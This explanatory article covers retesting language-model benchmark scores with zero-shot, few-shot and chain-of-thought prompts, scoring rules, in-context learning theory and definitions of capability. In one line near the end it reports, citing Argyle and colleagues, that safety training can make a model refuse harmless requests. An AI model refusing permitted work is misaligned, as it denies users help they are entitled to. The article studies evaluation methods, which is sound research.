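# Retesting a language model's benchmark score with one-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts

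## The prompting styles and the question a retest answers

A language model is a program that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. Researchers test its abilities on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report the share it gets right. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability the benchmark tests, or that the prompt, the text that puts the question to the model, failed to bring out an ability the model has. Researchers try to tell which with a prompting retest, in which they run the same questions through the same model again with a different style of prompt, for example one that puts a few solved examples before the question or asks the model to reason in writing.

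The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical case. While the developers were extending their model to long inputs, it scored about zero on the question-answering tasks in RULER, a benchmark for long texts, but performed normally on the retrieval and aggregation tasks. In its outputs, the model continued the question with plausible follow-up questions, which the scoring program counted as wrong answers. The developers attributed the result to prompt format.

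Misreading such a score can waste researchers' time. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, tested the open model GPT-NeoX-20B on ARC-Easy, a set of mostly four-option science questions. It scored 72.4% when the prompt contained only the question, and 26.5%, about what guessing would give, when the prompt listed the options and the model had to pick a letter. They write that if the lettered format had been standard, they could plausibly have concluded that their training data was worthless and spent many hours on the wrong problem. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, had already acknowledged that evaluators may find it "difficult to diagnose whether poor performance is a prompt- or model-related problem".

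Elicitation is any effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. A model has a capability deficit when it cannot do a task under any reasonable prompt. A low score under one prompt is only weak evidence of such a deficit.

### One problem in five prompts

A zero-shot prompt gives the instruction and the question but no solved examples:

```
Answer the question.

Question: A library has 14 maps. It lends out 9 and buys 6. How many maps are in the library now?
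Answer:
```

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, called this setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, since even a person may be unable to guess what form the answer should take. A one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, a solved example placed before the question:

```
Answer the question.

Question: A baker fills 5 trays with 4 rolls each and sells 7 rolls. How many rolls are left?
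Answer: The answer is 13.

Question: A library has 14 maps. It lends out 9 and buys 6. How many maps are in the library now?
Answer:
```

A few-shot prompt adds several:

```
Answer the question.

Question: A baker fills 5 trays with 4 rolls each and sells 7 rolls. How many rolls are left?
Answer: The answer is 13.

Question: Tom reads 12 pages on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday. How many pages does he read in all?
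Answer: The answer is 36.

Question: A bus carries 30 people. At one stop 8 get off and 3 get on. How many people are on the bus?
Answer: The answer is 25.

Question: A library has 14 maps. It lends out 9 and buys 6. How many maps are in the library now?
Answer:
```

Some authors call demonstrations "exemplars" or "shots", as Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024) note in *The Prompt Report*, a survey of prompting. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as fit in their model's input. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a range of 3 to 8 or more.

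All three prompts call for a direct answer, that is, an answer without written reasoning. A chain-of-thought prompt gets the model to write out its reasoning first. In the zero-shot version an instruction does the work:

```
Question: A library has 14 maps. It lends out 9 and buys 6. How many maps are in the library now?
Answer: Let's think step by step.
```

In the few-shot version the demonstrations include the reasoning:

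```
Answer the question.

Question: A baker fills 5 trays with 4 rolls each and sells 7 rolls. How many rolls are left?
Answer: 5 trays of 4 rolls make 20 rolls. 20 - 7 = 13. The answer is 13.

Question: Tom reads 12 pages on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday. How many pages does he read in all?
Answer: On Tuesday he reads 2 x 12 = 24 pages. 12 + 24 = 36. The answer is 36.

Question: A bus carries 30 people. At one stop 8 get off and 3 get on. How many people are on the bus?
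Answer: 30 - 8 = 22 people stay on. 22 + 3 = 25. The answer is 25.

Question: A library has 14 maps. It lends out 9 and buys 6. How many maps are in the library now?
Answer:
```

A few-shot chain-of-thought prompt differs from a few-shot prompt with direct answers only in that its examples show the working. In practice, the label covers more than one format. For example, the few-shot chain-of-thought template in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) includes both worked examples and the "step by step" sentence.

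Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, give the general form. The context C consists of an optional instruction I and k demonstrations, each a question x with its answer y:

C = {I, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ)}

For a new question x, the model M predicts the candidate answer y with the highest score f_M(y, C, x). A prompt with k = 0 demonstrations is zero-shot, one with k = 1 is one-shot, and so on. A chain-of-thought demonstration is a triple of question, reasoning and answer, in that order. The demonstrations are only text in the input, so they don't change M's weights.

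### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

How much a prompt has to explain depends on how developers trained the model. A base model has learned only to continue text. Given the library problem, it may well produce "11", but it could just as naturally produce another exercise, as on a page of exercises. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) observe in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* that a base model can struggle to infer the intended task from a short prompt, and that solved examples can resolve the ambiguity. Developers still evaluate base models because they compare small ones to decide what data to train a large one on.

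An instruction-tuned model has had further training in following instructions and answering questions, so a zero-shot prompt is a normal way to address it. A reasoning model has learned to write out long reasoning before its answer without being asked, so even a zero-shot prompt produces a chain of thought. Chain-of-thought results are usually compared with direct answers, and getting a direct answer from a reasoning model may require switching its reasoning off. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, tested their Greek-language models with reasoning on and off.

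### How an output becomes a score

Answer scoring is the rule that turns a model's output into right or wrong, and there are two main methods. One compares option probabilities. The evaluation program appends each candidate answer a to the prompt x and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words):

log P(a | x) = Σⱼ log P(aⱼ | x, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁)

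The candidate with the highest total counts as the model's choice. The candidates may be the full answer texts or just the letters A to D, and this difference explains the two GPT-NeoX-20B scores. Length also matters because every extra token lowers the total. Evaluators use both the raw total and the total divided by the number of tokens, and the two rules can give different winners. For example, one option might have two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, and another a single token with probability 0.25. The short option wins on the raw total, at −1.39 against −1.61, but the long option wins after dividing by the number of tokens, at −0.80 against −1.39.

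The other method lets the model write and then extracts an answer from the text. For zero-shot chain-of-thought prompts, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, first collected the model's reasoning, then fed it back with a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". They took the first number that followed, so "probably 375 and 376" gave 375. The choice of extraction rule can change the score a lot. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the same chain-of-thought outputs from five models had accuracies of 0.098 to 0.198 under one rule and 0.472 to 0.712 under another.

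Scoring by option probabilities is more common for base models, and extracting the answer from generated text is standard for models with further training. A chain-of-thought prompt needs generated text for either kind of model, because the model has to write its reasoning before the answer can depend on it.

### Where the styles came from

Few-shot prompting became prominent with GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter base model that Brown and colleagues at OpenAI presented in 2020. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 14.4% zero-shot, 25.3% one-shot and 41.5% few-shot. Brown and colleagues suggested that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike the model's training data. They therefore saw the poor zero-shot score as partly a result of how the task was presented.

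Chain-of-thought demonstrations followed in 2022, when Wei, Wang and colleagues wrote eight worked examples by hand and placed them before maths word problems (*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*). According to figures cited by Kojima and colleagues, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored 56.9% with these examples on GSM8K, a benchmark of such problems, up from 17.9% with ordinary few-shot prompts. Small models did not benefit. A few months later, Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples and added only the sentence "Let's think step by step". This raised the score of an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of word problems.

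Those models needed the help, but instruction tuning has since made zero-shot questions routine, and reasoning models write out their steps without being asked. A current model may therefore not gain as much from these prompts.

### The steps of a retest

A retest starts from a score under one prompt and holds three things fixed: the model, the questions and the answer scoring. In the notation above, only C changes. The retest uses the same version of the model, with the same settings for generating text. It also uses the same test items, and takes its demonstrations from elsewhere. Brown and colleagues drew their demonstrations from each task's training set where there was one. *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), a benchmark on physics measurements, reports that models in preliminary tests sometimes copied an answer from the demonstrations, so it uses no demonstration whose answer is also correct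 for the test question.

Scoring is the easiest of the three to get wrong. Kojima and colleagues tested a model on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, using two closing phrases to draw out the answer. With a phrase fitted to the answer format, the zero-shot prompt scored 12.7% and the chain-of-thought prompt 54.8%, an apparent gain of 42 points. With the plain phrase "The answer is", they scored 54.3% and 52.3%, so the gain disappeared. Guessing gets about half of such questions right, so the 12.7% score probably reflects answers in a form that the scoring rule could not use.

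The next step is to change the prompting style and, ideally, nothing else. GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, show how hard this is. The model scored 76.2% zero-shot, 72.5% one-shot and 86.4% few-shot, but the zero-shot prompt also had a different layout from the other two, so the difference between its score and theirs can't be attributed to the number of demonstrations alone. Wording also matters within a style. On MultiArith, Kojima and colleagues got 78.7% with "Let's think step by step" and 57.5% with "Let's think". Careful retesters therefore report their exact prompts and preferably try more than one per style.

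The last step is to compare. Kojima and colleagues' main experiment works as a retest of one model, the instruction-tuned GPT-3, on two benchmarks (the few-shot prompts have eight demonstrations):

| Prompting style | GSM8K (%) | MultiArith (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, direct answer | 10.4 | 17.7 |
| Few-shot, direct answer | 15.6 | 33.8 |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 40.7 | 78.7 |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | 48.7 | 93.0 |

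A researcher who retested the model on GSM8K only with solved examples would have seen a five-point gain and might have concluded that the model could not do the problems. Asking it to write out its reasoning showed that this conclusion would have been wrong.

When no style makes much difference, evaluators tend to treat the original scores as real. *LiveClin* (2026), a benchmark of clinical reasoning, reran every model with zero, one and three demonstrations from the same medical domain as the question. Most scores barely moved, though several open medical models did noticeably worse with demonstrations, and the paper concluded that the gaps between models mainly reflected real differences in capability. The retest makes it less likely that the zero-shot format was holding particular models back, but it varied only the number of demonstrations, which was the change that made little difference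 on GSM8K.

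## Theory: what solved examples and written reasoning change

Demonstrations give a model more information about the task, while writing out its reasoning lets it do more computation before it answers. Because the two methods correct different failures, a model that gains nothing from demonstrations may still gain from written reasoning.

### Demonstrations as task location

Brown and colleagues called language models "few-shot learners", which suggests that GPT-3 learns tasks from the examples in its prompt. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) argues that it often doesn't, and that the examples mainly point the model to a task it already learned in training, which the paper calls "task location". Ten pairs of French and English sentences contain too little vocabulary and grammar to teach translation, so a model that translates well after reading them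 must already have known both languages.

If examples mainly show the model which task to do, a better zero-shot prompt should work as well. Reynolds and McDonell tested this on French-to-English translation with two smaller versions of GPT-3. They used BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. With the prompt format from the GPT-3 paper, the larger of the two models scored 18.7 zero-shot and 27.9 with ten demonstrations. With a plainer format, just the name of each language followed by a colon, it scored 33.3 zero-shot, and ten demonstrations raised that only to 33.4. Under the original zero-shot prompt, the model often didn't try to translate and instead added another French sentence or printed blanks as if for a student to fill in. Reynolds and McDonell recommend reporting scores with and without such outputs, so that readers can tell bad translations from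 missing ones.

A single demonstration in the colon format lowered the score to 27.6, because the model treated the example as part of a continuing story. The experiment covers one task and two models, so it is evidence that task location can explain a few-shot gain, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### A Bayesian account

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) gives a mathematical account of it. To predict the next word during training, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading. A biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Given a prompt that says Einstein was German and Gandhi was Indian and ends with "Marie Curie was", the model can use the same skill to infer what the examples share and answer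 "Polish".

On this account, the model's prediction is an average over possible tasks t, weighted by how probable each task is given the prompt:

P(answer | prompt) = Σₜ P(answer | t, prompt) · P(t | prompt)

(Xie and colleagues write an integral, which also covers tasks that vary continuously.) By Bayes' rule, a task's weight is proportional to its weight before the model reads the prompt, times how well the task predicts what the prompt contains:

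P(t | prompt) ∝ P(t) · P(prompt | t)

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, illustrate the formula with the prompt "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA → ?", where the task could be naming capitals or largest cities. Suppose the model starts with a weight of 0.7 on capitals and 0.3 on largest cities, and each task gives a probability of 0.9 to an answer that fits it and 0.05 to one that fits only the other task. Tokyo and Paris fit both tasks, so the weights don't change, and Washington gets a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.645. If the examples are instead "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul", the weights become proportional to 0.7 × 0.05² = 0.00175 for capitals and 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.243 for largest cities. Largest cities now have over 99% of the weight, and the most likely answer changes to New York, with a probability of about 0.89, even though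 the new examples contain no facts about the United States.

Xie and colleagues prove that a language model infers the right task as demonstrations accumulate, provided that each one carries enough evidence to outweigh the misleading effect of the prompt's unusual layout. In ordinary text, for example, "Mahatma Gandhi" rarely follows "German". The proof assumes artificial text generated by simple random processes called hidden Markov models, and a language model that has learned their statistics perfectly. When the researchers trained small models on such text, accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. In some settings, though, accuracy was lower with a few demonstrations than with none, and recovered only as more were added. They suspect that the layout initially interferes with the model's predictions. This may partly explain why GPT-3 scored lower one-shot than zero-shot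 on LAMBADA.

The account also predicts that the wording of an instruction matters most when there are few demonstrations. Tong and colleagues prove that the effect of wording has an upper limit, which shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations unless they carry different wrong instructions. A zero-shot score is therefore the most vulnerable to poor wording. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) extends the analysis to instructions that training never paired with the task, such as "revert" in the Indian English sense of "reply". Under the paper's assumptions, enough consistent examples can still outweigh the misleading word.

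Demonstrations can't do the same for a missing task, because if P(t) is zero, the product stays zero however many examples the prompt contains. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, in-context learning failed on concepts absent from the training text.

### Demonstrations with random answers

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested how much the answers in demonstrations matter by making many of them wrong. They used six language models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, and 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. They compared prompts with correct labels to prompts with labels drawn at random, so a positive film review might be labeled "negative". Random labels lowered the scores of nearly all the models by only 0 to 5 points.

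Min and colleagues then changed other features of the demonstrations. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels directly. Replacing the normal inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. When the demonstrations no longer paired inputs with labels, the models scored about the same as they did with no demonstrations, or worse. Most of the benefit therefore came from the list of possible labels, the type of text and the layout. They conclude that the models had already learned in training how, for example, a review relates to its sentiment, and that a plain zero-shot score can understate this ability.

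Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) came to a similar view in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* by deleting text from few-shot prompts for turning programming requests into logical formulas. They kept a cut only if the formulas in the model's output stayed the same. Across six open models, they could remove an average of 65% of the demonstrations' characters. The cuts tended to remove explanatory prose and leave identifiers and logical expressions. Such a rigid output format probably makes layout more important than usual.

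### When demonstrations teach something new

Labels did matter in some of Min and colleagues' tests. For example, the model GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on one set of financial texts when the labels were random. Random labels are also a weak test of learning, since they contain no consistent rule to learn.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels on the solved examples, so that positive examples were marked "negative" and negative ones "positive". A model that follows such examples will score below 50% against the true answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% with all of them reversed, so it was following the examples even though they contradicted the ordinary meaning of the words. Smaller models barely changed their answers. Instruction tuning could make a model less likely to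 follow reversed labels. Google's PaLM fell to as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned version never fell clearly below guessing. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated recognising a known task from learning a new one. On 16 classification datasets, they measured recognition by giving the demonstrations random labels. To measure learning, they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, reassigned for every test question. Even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters showed recognition, beating guessing by about 10 points with eight demonstrations. Recognition improved little with model size, while learning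 improved with both size and the number of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with arbitrary labels as with normal ones. Pan and colleagues say this could still be an advanced kind of recognition, in which the model matches the pattern to something from its training. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) makes such matching harder with a prompt in which lines of invented words ending in "om" go with "quil" and lines ending in "ak" go with "zorp".

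When a large model scores higher with few-shot prompts, the examples may therefore have clarified the task or taught the model a simple rule. Teaching is a plausible explanation when the task is to sort texts under arbitrary labels, but much less so for arithmetic or science questions, because a handful of solved problems can hardly teach the skill. How models use the examples internally is still unclear, according to Dong and colleagues.

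### Why a direct answer limits computation

Written reasoning helps with a limit of the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models. To predict a token, a transformer passes the text through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. Each layer processes all positions in parallel but needs the previous layer's results, so the number of layers caps how many dependent steps the model can carry out before it produces a token. If the first token has to be the answer, the model must do all the work in one pass.

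The following problem needs many steps in sequence:

```
Question: Five cards lie in a row: A B C D E. Swap the cards in places 1 and 3, then 2 and 5, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 2, then 4 and 5, then 2 and 4. Which card is now in place 4?

Start:         A B C D E
Swap 1 and 3:  C B A D E
Swap 2 and 5:  C E A D B
Swap 3 and 4:  C E D A B
Swap 1 and 2:  E C D A B
Swap 4 and 5:  E C D B A
Swap 2 and 4:  E B D C A
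Answer: C
```

To answer directly, the model has to produce "C" straight away. When it writes out its steps, each line becomes part of the input, so it only has to apply one swap to the line above. A large model may well have enough layers to work through six swaps without written steps, especially as it can combine neighbouring swaps in parallel. But combining 1,000 swaps in pairs takes about ten rounds, and the number of rounds grows with the list. Complexity theorists believe, though they haven't proved, that no shortcut avoids this growth. If they're right, a model with a fixed number of layers can't solve a long enough list without written steps.

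Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much an idealised transformer gains from writing. For a question of length n:

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that suit very shallow parallel circuits (the class TC⁰) |
| About log n | Slightly more at best |
| Proportional to n | Also anything a machine with a fixed number of states can track, including the card problem |
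| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time (the class P) |

The gains in the last two rows assume a small change to the standard architecture. The results also describe what a transformer could do with ideal weights, which training may never find.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* by training transformers on four tasks. One was modular addition, which suits parallel computation, so theory predicts little need for written steps. The others were repeated rearrangement (a general form of the card problem), repeated squaring and evaluating logic circuits. On these three, models that answered directly needed a great many layers or failed, while models that wrote out steps needed only a few layers. In a retest, a chain-of-thought prompt should therefore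 help most where each step depends on the last, and least where the question asks for a single remembered fact.

The reasoning also has to come before the answer. Reynolds and McDonell warned that once a model has given an answer, any further text merely rationalises it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, compare answering directly to trying to solve a problem as a student without pen and paper. They say that reasoning models may likewise fail when allowed few reasoning tokens and succeed when allowed more.

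Written reasoning can also break an unfamiliar task into familiar steps. In Tong and colleagues' analysis, this works when the model has learned each subtask well and the prompt makes the steps clear. Errors add up across steps, and a model that can do five steps but not the sixth can still fail with a chain-of-thought prompt.

### Gains from invalid reasoning

Chain-of-thought demonstrations may work because the model imitates their logic. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues tested this in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), using BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater. They compared direct answers with two chain-of-thought prompts, each containing three demonstrations per task. One prompt used valid reasoning, and the other used invalid reasoning that still ended in the right answer. One invalid demonstration simplified "not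 not True" to "not True" on the grounds that English does not allow multiple negatives.

The model, OpenAI's Codex, did best on average when the prompt showed valid reasoning. It did almost as well with invalid reasoning, and worse when it answered directly. Results varied greatly between tasks, and no prompt was best on all of them. Schaeffer and colleagues also found mistakes in the standard demonstrations for at least three of the tasks, including one that gave 123 as the product of −61 and −3. The earlier researchers who wrote those demonstrations confirmed the errors.

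Schaeffer and colleagues say there is "questionable evidence" that such gains come from logical reasoning. Their experiment is good evidence that Codex didn't need valid logic in the demonstrations, but weaker evidence about the reasoning Codex then wrote, because they scored only the final answers. The invalid demonstrations also kept much that could help, including the topic, the answer format, correct final answers and the practice of writing steps first. Li and colleagues take similar earlier findings as a sign that the form of a chain of thought matters at least as much as its content. The prompt "Let's think step by step" fits this view, since it contains no logic to imitate. But some content does seem to matter. Min and colleagues cite an experiment by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh in which wrong equations did little harm, but reasoning taken from a different question lowered performance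 significantly.

A gain from a chain-of-thought prompt shows that the model gets more answers right when it writes out steps before answering. Before calling this reasoning ability, a researcher would want to check whether the steps are correct and whether altering them changes the answer.

### Which style should cure which failure

These results suggest a different remedy for each common cause of a low score. One cause is distracting wording, such as a question that resembles an easier task. Some of the "inverse scaling" tests, on which larger models do worse, contain questions of this kind.

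| Cause | Example | Style that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Misread task | The model adds a French sentence instead of translating | A clearer zero-shot prompt, or a few-shot prompt |
| Wrong answer format | The model writes "eleven" where the scoring program expects "11" | A one-shot or few-shot prompt |
| Too few sequential steps | The model has to name the card at once | A zero-shot or few-shot chain-of-thought prompt |
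| Distracting wording | The model answers a more familiar question | Several demonstrations of the intended task, or new wording; a zero-shot prompt if the demonstrations are the distraction |
| Missing knowledge | The answer depends on a fact that the model never learned | None, unless the prompt supplies the fact |

Kojima and colleagues' GSM8K results show how the table can help diagnose a model's problem. Their model gained far more from the instruction to think step by step than from solved examples, so its main problem was probably that it didn't write out the steps, rather than that it misunderstood the task. A researcher who had tried only the few-shot chain-of-thought prompt would have seen a large gain without knowing whether the examples or the written reasoning caused it.

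## Theory: what a passed or failed retest says about capability

Suppose a retest raises a model's score from 10% to 40%, or leaves it at 10%. What we can infer about the model's ability from either result depends on what counts as having an ability and how often a prompt fails to bring out one the model has.

### Competence and performance

This question rests on the distinction between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Competence was a speaker's idealised knowledge of a grammar, and performance was the speaker's actual use of the language, which memory limits, distractions and slips of the tongue can spoil, as Millière explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024). Millière and Rathkopf adapt the terms to language models. For them, performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is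 the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

Performance does not always match competence. A student who cheats passes a test without competence, and an anxious student may fail one despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf observe that people who study language models apply the distinction almost entirely to successes. These researchers ask whether a model with a good score lacks competence, but seldom whether a model with a bad score has it. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that this comes from a reasonable wish not to credit models with human abilities too easily.

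*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a misleading failure. A false-belief test checks whether a child understands that another person can be mistaken, but she may fail because the wording of the question confuses her. Similarly, a base model may be unable to reply in the format such a test requires and still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

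The analogy with people is loose. Millière points out that many human failures have temporary causes that an experimenter can control. He thinks a model's failure under mismatched test conditions is not quite the same, at least as linguists use the terms. A retest only has to show whether the same model would do better under another prompt, so the looser sense is enough.

### Three factors that can hide competence

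Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of "auxiliary factor", their term for a cause of failure that isn't part of the ability under test.

The first is a task demand, something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank compared two ways of testing whether a model can distinguish the grammatical "every child has studied" from the ungrammatical "every child have studied." They asked the model which sentence was better English, and they also compared the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results. Judging sentences on request is a separate skill from keeping track of grammar, so asking the model can understate its grammatical ability. Solved examples can remove a task demand, as they did in a retest on nested grammar, but researchers don't always agree on what counts as one. For example, they disagree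 about whether the need to count letters is a task demand in letter-string analogies.

The second factor is a limit on computation at test time, such as the one a direct answer imposes. Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental model, built by Geiping and colleagues, that can repeat its internal processing a varying number of times without writing anything. It had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because something was too big to fit. After a few rounds it favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". The model and the prompt stayed the same, so a low score can have a cause that rewording the prompt doesn't address.

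The third factor is interference between mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. The network developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier kept lowering its score on new problems until further training removed those answers.

A retest with demonstrations can remove a task demand, and a chain-of-thought prompt can ease the limit on computation. Interference is harder to remove by prompting, because the competing mechanism may stay active whatever the prompt. Millière and Rathkopf say the most direct way to tell whether an auxiliary factor is lowering a score is to look inside the model.

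### Two definitions of capability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) offers an informal definition of capability designed for testing. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it does so under some "reasonable" prompt, one that doesn't effectively provide the capability itself. In the paper's example of translating single words from French to English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French-English dictionary isn't. The capability is hidden from testers if a prompt that works exists but they don't know it.

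The definition leaves out abilities that only further training would bring out. It therefore fits a prompting retest, which leaves the model's weights alone.

The other definition, from Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, is roughly that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". An output counts as an attempt at a task if doing that task is the best explanation of the output, and they don't assume that a model has intentions. They suggest checking whether the output changes when the tester alters something that matters to the task, and stays the same when the alteration doesn't matter to it.

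The library problem from the first section, whose answer is 11, shows how the check works. If the library lends out 8 maps instead of 9, a model that is doing the arithmetic should answer 12. If only the word "maps" changes to "books", it should still answer 11. A model that answers 11 in all three cases is probably not calculating.

Harding and Sharadin turn this into a test procedure. The tester asks the model many questions under several sets of conditions, including different prompts, and discards the outputs that don't count as attempts. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability. They advise caution when few outputs remain. For example, 19 right answers out of 20 attempts would be weak evidence if the other 980 outputs had been discarded.

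The two definitions often agree. Both allow the tester to search for the prompt that suits the model best, and both rule out a prompt such as "Whatever I ask, output 57" followed by a sum whose answer is 57. Greenblatt and colleagues would rule it out because the prompt supplies the answer. Harding and Sharadin would do so because changing the numbers in the sum would not change the output.

The two definitions can give different results for a model that refuses. Suppose safety training worked so well that a model never produced hate speech under any prompt. The model would lack the capability on the first definition but might still have it on the second, because it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin accept that this is a problem, because people would want to say that training had removed the ability. They suggest a possible amendment that considers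 only the actions practically available to the model.

Memorised test questions are easier to handle under the second definition. A model that has seen a benchmark's answers in training can score highly even with a reasonable prompt. Altering the questions may expose the problem, which inspecting the prompt would not.

Harding and Sharadin also suggest that demonstrations make a model more likely to attempt the intended task, while a chain-of-thought prompt makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. A retester who records attempts and successes separately can see which has changed.

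### Why one success outweighs many failures

On Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, a claim of ability says that at least one prompt works, and a claim of inability says that none does. Let R be the set of reasonable prompts, acc(M, p) the accuracy of model M with prompt p on representative questions, and δ the accuracy that counts as success:

M can do the task: acc(M, p) ≥ δ for at least one p in R

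M cannot do the task: acc(M, p) < δ for every p in R

One prompt that reaches δ refutes the second statement. No number of failed prompts can prove inability, because each failure rules out only the prompt that was tried, and R has no practical limit. Greenblatt and colleagues also conclude that it is difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, because a hard-to-find prompt might still bring it out.

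Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tell social scientists in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* that one successful demonstration is enough to show a potential capacity, but one failure doesn't justify sweeping claims that the capacity is absent. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) likewise holds that an isolated failure is rarely enough to rule out an ability that other evidence supports. *Agentic Large Language Models* appears to disagree about success, warning that passing a single test doesn't establish a capacity.

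Much of the disagreement disappears once "success" is defined. A single right answer may be luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every word at random, which will occasionally answer a question correctly without having any real ability. To refute a claim of inability, a model must score clearly above guessing on many representative questions, under a prompt that doesn't do the task for it. One such prompt is enough, even if the model fails with ten others.

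An ability that appears under only one unusual wording may matter little to ordinary users. Harding and Sharadin therefore distinguish a model's general ability from its ability in the setting where people will use it. A retest with an elaborate prompt can show that the model has the general ability without showing whether it has the ability in that setting.

Even many failed attempts do not prove that a model lacks a capability. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using the models' internal activity. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

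A model may be unable to give an answer that can be picked out from its internal activity. Gekhman and colleagues also used only one wording per question, so another prompt might have drawn out some of the missing answers. Their result is still a good reason not to treat repeated failure under one prompt as proof that the model doesn't know the answer. Zero-shot scores can't settle the question either. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a latent ability and one without it can start from identical zero-shot performance.

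Argyle and colleagues list four possible causes of a failure. The task may be beyond any language model, or only beyond the one tested. Safety training may interfere, for instance by making the model refuse harmless requests. Or the researcher may have prompted the model badly. They warn against mistaking a bad prompt for a limit of the technology, and against the opposite mistake, which can lead to a long and fruitless search for better wording.

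One of their own examples shows how easy it is to make the first mistake. They cite counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" as a task beyond any language model, after several leading models had publicly got it wrong. Millière and Rathkopf say that models struggle to count reliably without a programming tool or a sophisticated chain-of-thought prompt. That suggests the models failed at least partly because of how people had prompted them.

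### Whether the prompt supplied the ability

One objection to a passed retest is that the new prompt gave the solution away. Greenblatt and colleagues' dictionary has a close real counterpart in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, where Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on Kalamang, a newly documented language that they take to be absent from the training of such models. Its translations from English scored 11.0 with no help and 29.1 with a word list in the prompt on chrF++, which measures the overlap of letters and words with a reference translation.

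The gain is real and shows that Gemini can use a word list, but not that it could already translate into Kalamang. In Reynolds and McDonell's French translations, by contrast, the demonstrations contained too little to teach the language. Demonstrations can therefore reveal an ability or supply part of it, depending on how much of the answer they contain.

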